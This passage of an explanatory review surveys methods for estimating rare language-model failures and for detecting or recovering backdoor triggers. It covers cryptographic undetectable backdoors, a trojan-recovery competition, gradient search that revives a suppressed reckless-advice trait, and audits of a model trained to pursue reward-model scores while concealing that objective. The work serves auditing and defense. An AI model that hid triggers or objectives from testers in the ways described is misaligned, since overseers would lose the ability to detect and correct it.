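They penalized each estimate according to its ratio to the true value. An estimate ten times too low received a penalty of 6.7 points, and one ten times too high received 1.4. The table shows the average penalty over the eight kinds of input.

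| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (equivalent to random sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the target's score | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Gradient, each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Gradient, random walk over whole inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both gradient methods beat the activation methods at every size. The random walk did best on the largest model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Even the largest model was tiny, though, and the inputs were made of independently chosen tokens. The failure was a single token, which a developer could easily filter out, whereas more important failures usually develop over many tokens.

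### When the estimate is zero

The gradient methods also had a weakness that this scoring partly concealed. For the rarest targets they often found no failing input, so their estimate was exactly zero and its loss was infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester in practice wouldn't have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. They used a loss function that stays finite when the estimate is zero and has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also improved the recombination method's results by fixing a bug in it, and added their own method, which searches in activation space.

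Their method estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of fairly common ones. It starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and ranks them by how close the target token is to being the model's top prediction. It sets a threshold that excludes the bottom 60%, replaces those with copies of the rest, and moves all 2,000 at random without letting any fall below the threshold. Then it raises the threshold and repeats. Each round multiplies the estimate by about 0.4, so a probability of 10⁻⁸ takes about 20 rounds. The method uses a gradient only to keep the activations typical of ordinary inputs, while the rising threshold moves them toward the failure.

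On the four-layer model, the average costs were as follows.

| Method | Both errors cost about the same | Underestimates cost far more |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, each position separately | 707 | 538,000 |
| Gradient, random walk over whole inputs | 380 | 279,000 |
| Recombined activations | 47 | 857 |
| Search in activation space | 28 | 4,547 |

The gradient searches over inputs ranked last under both ways of penalizing errors because they produced estimates of zero. The order of the other two methods depends on which penalty is used. Recombination tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, which counts against it in a neutral comparison but is useful when the main concern is missing a danger. Parulekar and Liu therefore suggest that recombination might be preferable for auditing catastrophic risks.

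As with latent perturbations, this search may reach extreme activations that no text produces. The comparisons for the rarest events are also rough, because at a probability of 10⁻⁹ the 4.3 billion reference samples contain only about four hits.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A developer can also estimate the probability of rare failures without gradients or access to activations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that the model almost always refuses may still get a harmful answer one time in a million. These probabilities show how close the model is to failing, even if no test produces a failure.

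Jones and colleagues found that −ln(−ln P) tends to rise in a straight line with ln n, where P is the chance that the most dangerous of n queries produces a harmful answer. They fit the line to the ten most dangerous queries in a test set and extend it to larger n. Suppose P is 10⁻⁶ for the most dangerous query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the most dangerous in 1,000. Then −ln P has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5, and if the line holds, it will fall by the same factor each time n grows another tenfold. P should be about 0.2% for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the most dangerous in 100,000.

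Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method mainly on versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. From 900 queries, they forecast the highest chance of failure for any single query among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. They didn't test forecasts more than three orders of magnitude ahead, or cases where the queries in use differ from those in testing. They see optimization as a complement to forecasting that makes different errors. It can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice, and it can miss real ones by searching the wrong kind of input or getting stuck.

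Extrapolation works only if ordinary queries come close to triggering the failure. If a model misbehaves only on a secret phrase, none of the test queries comes close, so their chances of causing the failure contain no information about the phrase.

### Triggers with no partial credit

Suppose the trigger for a trojan, also called a backdoor, is a phrase of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so there are 10⁵⁰ possible phrases. If each correct token made the forbidden output slightly more likely, a tester could work out the phrase one position at a time, in at most 10 × 100,000 = 1 million tries. Using the gradient to choose which tokens to try would reduce that number further.

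If the model responds only to an exact match, a phrase with nine of its ten tokens correct has the same effect as one with none. No swap improves the score until the one that completes the trigger, so the slope is zero at any phrase the search is likely to try. Gradient search is then no better than random guessing among 10⁵⁰ phrases.

A tester with the weights might still read the phrase from them, since the model has to store something to recognize it. Storing only a cryptographic hash of the phrase would prevent this. The hash is a number that is easy to compute from the phrase but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. The network could check any phrase against the hash, but a tester who found the hash in the weights couldn't work out the phrase.

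Wu and Hilton use hashing to show that estimating the probability of a failure can be much easier than finding an input that causes it. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random. A tiny probability doesn't make a backdoor safe, because the person who planted it can type the trigger phrase whenever they like, even if users will almost never type it by chance.

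### What cryptography rules out

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) made this kind of limit precise in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, without the bank being able to find out.

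In one construction, the company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. Applications that carry a valid signature in their small details get the answer the company wants, and the classifier treats all others normally. A tester limited to queries can't feasibly find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing some of the company's doctored applications doesn't help the tester make a new one. The backdoor can also survive further training by the bank.

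That guarantee covers only behavioral testing. Goldwasser and colleagues give a different construction for the case where testers have the weights. It works for simple networks that use a layer of randomly chosen features. The company runs the standard training procedure on the correct data but tampers with the random numbers. No efficient test, even one that examines all the weights and training data, can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network.

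Suppose honest training produced a classifier with no small input changes that cause errors. The construction could then produce a second classifier in which every input has such a change, and no efficient test could tell the two apart. A gradient search that reliably found those changes would be such a test, so it can't exist if the assumptions hold.

Those assumptions are substantial. The tester must have limited computing power, and certain mathematical problems must be as hard as cryptographers believe. The main construction for testers who have the weights relies on the hardness of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Someone must also have deliberately built the backdoor and controlled either the finished model or the randomness in its training.

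The closest result for language models comes from Draguns and colleagues (2024). *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that they wrote cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They wanted a backdoor that testers couldn't set off even with full access to the weights. Here too, the difficulty comes from weights constructed by hand, not from training.

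A developer may be able to disable such a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training run, including its random numbers, or adding noise to every input so that small hidden signals no longer work. The noise has to be larger than the signal, whose size the developer may not know, and too much noise makes the model useless.

### Planted triggers that testers recovered

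Testers have done much better against backdoors planted through training data. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition whose organizers trained five copies of Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests, each with a different secret string that switched the refusals off. Participants had the weights and a separate model that scored how harmful an answer was. For each copy, they had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible.

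The runner-up, Kryštof Mitka, recovered one trigger exactly, a phrase about apple juice. He found another, a slogan about global warming, except for its final exclamation mark. The incomplete slogan scored −7.33 on the organizers' scale, where lower means more harmful, and the full trigger scored −7.52. The same copy of the model scored about 1.8 with no trigger, so it evidently didn't need an exact match.

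Both leading teams relied on comparing the five copies. The copies all started from the same model, so the stored numbers for most tokens should have stayed similar across them, while those for a copy's own trigger tokens should have changed. The winning team listed the 1,000 tokens that differed most between each pair of copies and kept those that set one copy apart from all the others. This left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens for each of four copies, which cut the number of possible five-token strings from about 3 × 10²² to between 39 million and 916 million, few enough for a random search to make progress.

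Gradients also helped. Two of the copies usually refused in the same words, so the winning team used gradients to search for strings that made that refusal less likely. On one of these copies, the search found a string that scored as more harmful than the planted trigger (−7.09 against −5.18) and shared no tokens with it. The string shows that the model can fail, but it doesn't reveal what was planted, and removing it would leave the real trigger working. The third-placed team used a genetic algorithm and found that its greedy coordinate gradient steps brought the largest improvements.

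The task was easier than a real audit. The organizers had put the trigger in a quarter of the training examples to make it strong, and told participants that a backdoor existed and what form it took. A real auditor is also unlikely to have four sibling models for comparison, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge.

A later paper, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), introduces a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary. A tester can calculate it from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model or knowing that it has a backdoor. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase. In eight models trained with a penalty, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although it still ranked first at some individual place in the weights. The top-ranked token is only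 part of the phrase, but a search for the rest can start from it.

Triggers planted during a model's initial training also leave traces. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights in which a trigger switched the language of the output. They looked for the attention heads, which move information between tokens, that mattered most for the trigger and for the choice of language in general. The two top-ten lists had between three and six heads in common. The trigger was using heads that the model also uses to choose a language, which gives a tester a reason to look there.

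### Bringing back a suppressed trait

The competition's triggers were strings that anyone could type, but Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested gradient search on a trigger that users can't type. They were trying to improve inoculation prompting, a safety method in which developers train a model on bad examples with an explicit instruction to behave badly. The model learns to link the behavior to the instruction and shows it less when the instruction is absent. But any user can type the instruction and bring the behavior back.

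Africa and Holmes replaced the instruction with an invented token, trained it to stand for the bad behavior, and deleted it from the finished model. They did this with Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and the behavior was reckless advice about extreme sports or finance. The trait returned when they put the token back, so it was still in the weights. But 21 handwritten prompts, including translations of the original instruction and look-alikes of the token, made the models' answers barely more dangerous than those of the original models.

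They then ran greedy coordinate gradient for 250 steps to optimize a 20-token system prompt. The objective was the difference between the log-probabilities of a reckless answer and its safe rewrite. They allowed only prompts that a user could type, and checked that the typed text would produce the same tokens. The table shows the share of answers that gave dangerous advice a novice might believe, under the most effective of three prompts.

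| Model and topic | Original model | Trained with an English instruction | Trained with the deleted token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sports | 15.0% | 21.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen, finance | 3.5% | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| Gemma, sports | 4.5% | 78.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemma, finance | 11.0% | 60.5% | 52.5% |
| OLMo, sports | 15.5% | 75.0% | 41.5% |
| OLMo, finance | 8.0% | 50.0% | 24.5% |

The search brought the trait back on Gemma and OLMo, where handwritten prompts had mostly failed, but it didn't find the hidden trigger. Every prompt it produced was an explicit request for wrong or misleading advice, mixed with unreadable tokens, and the models' activations stayed far from the state that the deleted token produces. On Gemma, prompts computed against the version with the English instruction also worked on the version with the deleted token, so an attacker wouldn't need the second model's weights. Africa and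 Holmes expect an ordinary filter could catch such odd prompts.

The result on Qwen is harder to interpret. For sports, the search did poorly even on the version with the English instruction, where the answers reached an average danger score of only 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. A handwritten prompt had raised that version's score by 0.46 over the original model's, so the search missed an effective prompt that a person could write. Its failure on the deleted-token version for sports is therefore weak evidence that there was no easy way to bring out the trait. For finance, the same search worked well on the English version and still failed on the deleted-token version, which makes that conclusion more plausible. In both cases, a tester who saw only the search results could have concluded that Qwen had lost a trait it still had.

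### Audits for hidden objectives

A model may also have a hidden objective that affects many of its answers. The auditor then has plenty of examples but must work out what they have in common. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained such a model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). It was trained to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the automatic graders used in training, even where users would not want it. They also trained it not to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

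The three teams that found it had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The successful teams searched the training data, questioned the model in ways meant to expose what was hidden, and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into features people can often interpret. Because these teams had both the weights and the data, the contest doesn't show how much the weights alone contributed. Using a sparse autoencoder does require the weights, but it's a way to read activations, not to follow a gradient to a failure input.

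*AuditBench* (2026) tested tools more systematically, using an AI agent to investigate 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior. The agent did best with black-box tools, particularly those in which another model generates many varied prompts for the target. Tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped, but several that produced good evidence on their own didn't make the agent more successful. Models were harder to audit when developers had planted the behavior by training them on example conversations rather than on documents describing the behavior.

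### Whether training could produce a cryptographic trigger

The cryptographic backdoors show that a network can contain a trigger no search will find, but not that training would ever put one there. Kaneko proves that, under certain conditions, one common way of planting backdoors can't produce such a trigger.

The proof concerns an attacker who influences training only through labels, by marking some examples as triggers and pairing them with the bad behavior. If the attack works, the trained model can tell new triggers from other inputs, so the training procedure has learned the rule that separates them from the attacker's examples. A defender with the same number of labeled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. This attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn in this way.

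Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's model recognized the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, each number was multiplied by a secret number, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance. The attacker's models reached 82% to 87% on their training examples, so they had memorized examples without learning the rule.

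This result is encouraging for testers, but the defender in the proof already has a representative set of triggers. A tester usually has none, and the difficulty is finding the first one. Kaneko states that access to the weights doesn't supply these examples.

In one experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. The defender used PICCOLO, an existing method for reconstructing triggers from a model, to propose inputs that might set off the backdoor. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With nine, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did. These triggers were nothing like cryptographic ones and were easy to plant, but requiring more strings at once was enough to make the search fail.

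Ordinary training has no attacker, but it also adjusts a model step by step according to its performance on examples. It has trouble learning a rule when getting the rule partly right doesn't improve performance, as in the hard version of Kaneko's test. It is therefore unlikely to build a cryptographic lock by accident, and more likely to produce triggers like the global warming slogan, which still worked with a piece missing. This is an inference from a few planted cases, since nobody can list the unnoticed triggers that ordinary training has produced.

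The inference is weakest for capable models that can reason or use tools. Kaneko's proof doesn't cover systems that consult an outside program to check the trigger, and an AI agent that can run code can use software for hashes and signatures. A model might also choose its own trigger. In Hubinger's argument for relaxed adversarial training, for example, the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048. A model wouldn't need training examples of these factors, because it could recognize them by multiplying them together. It wouldn't have learned that rule from labels, so the proof wouldn't apply.
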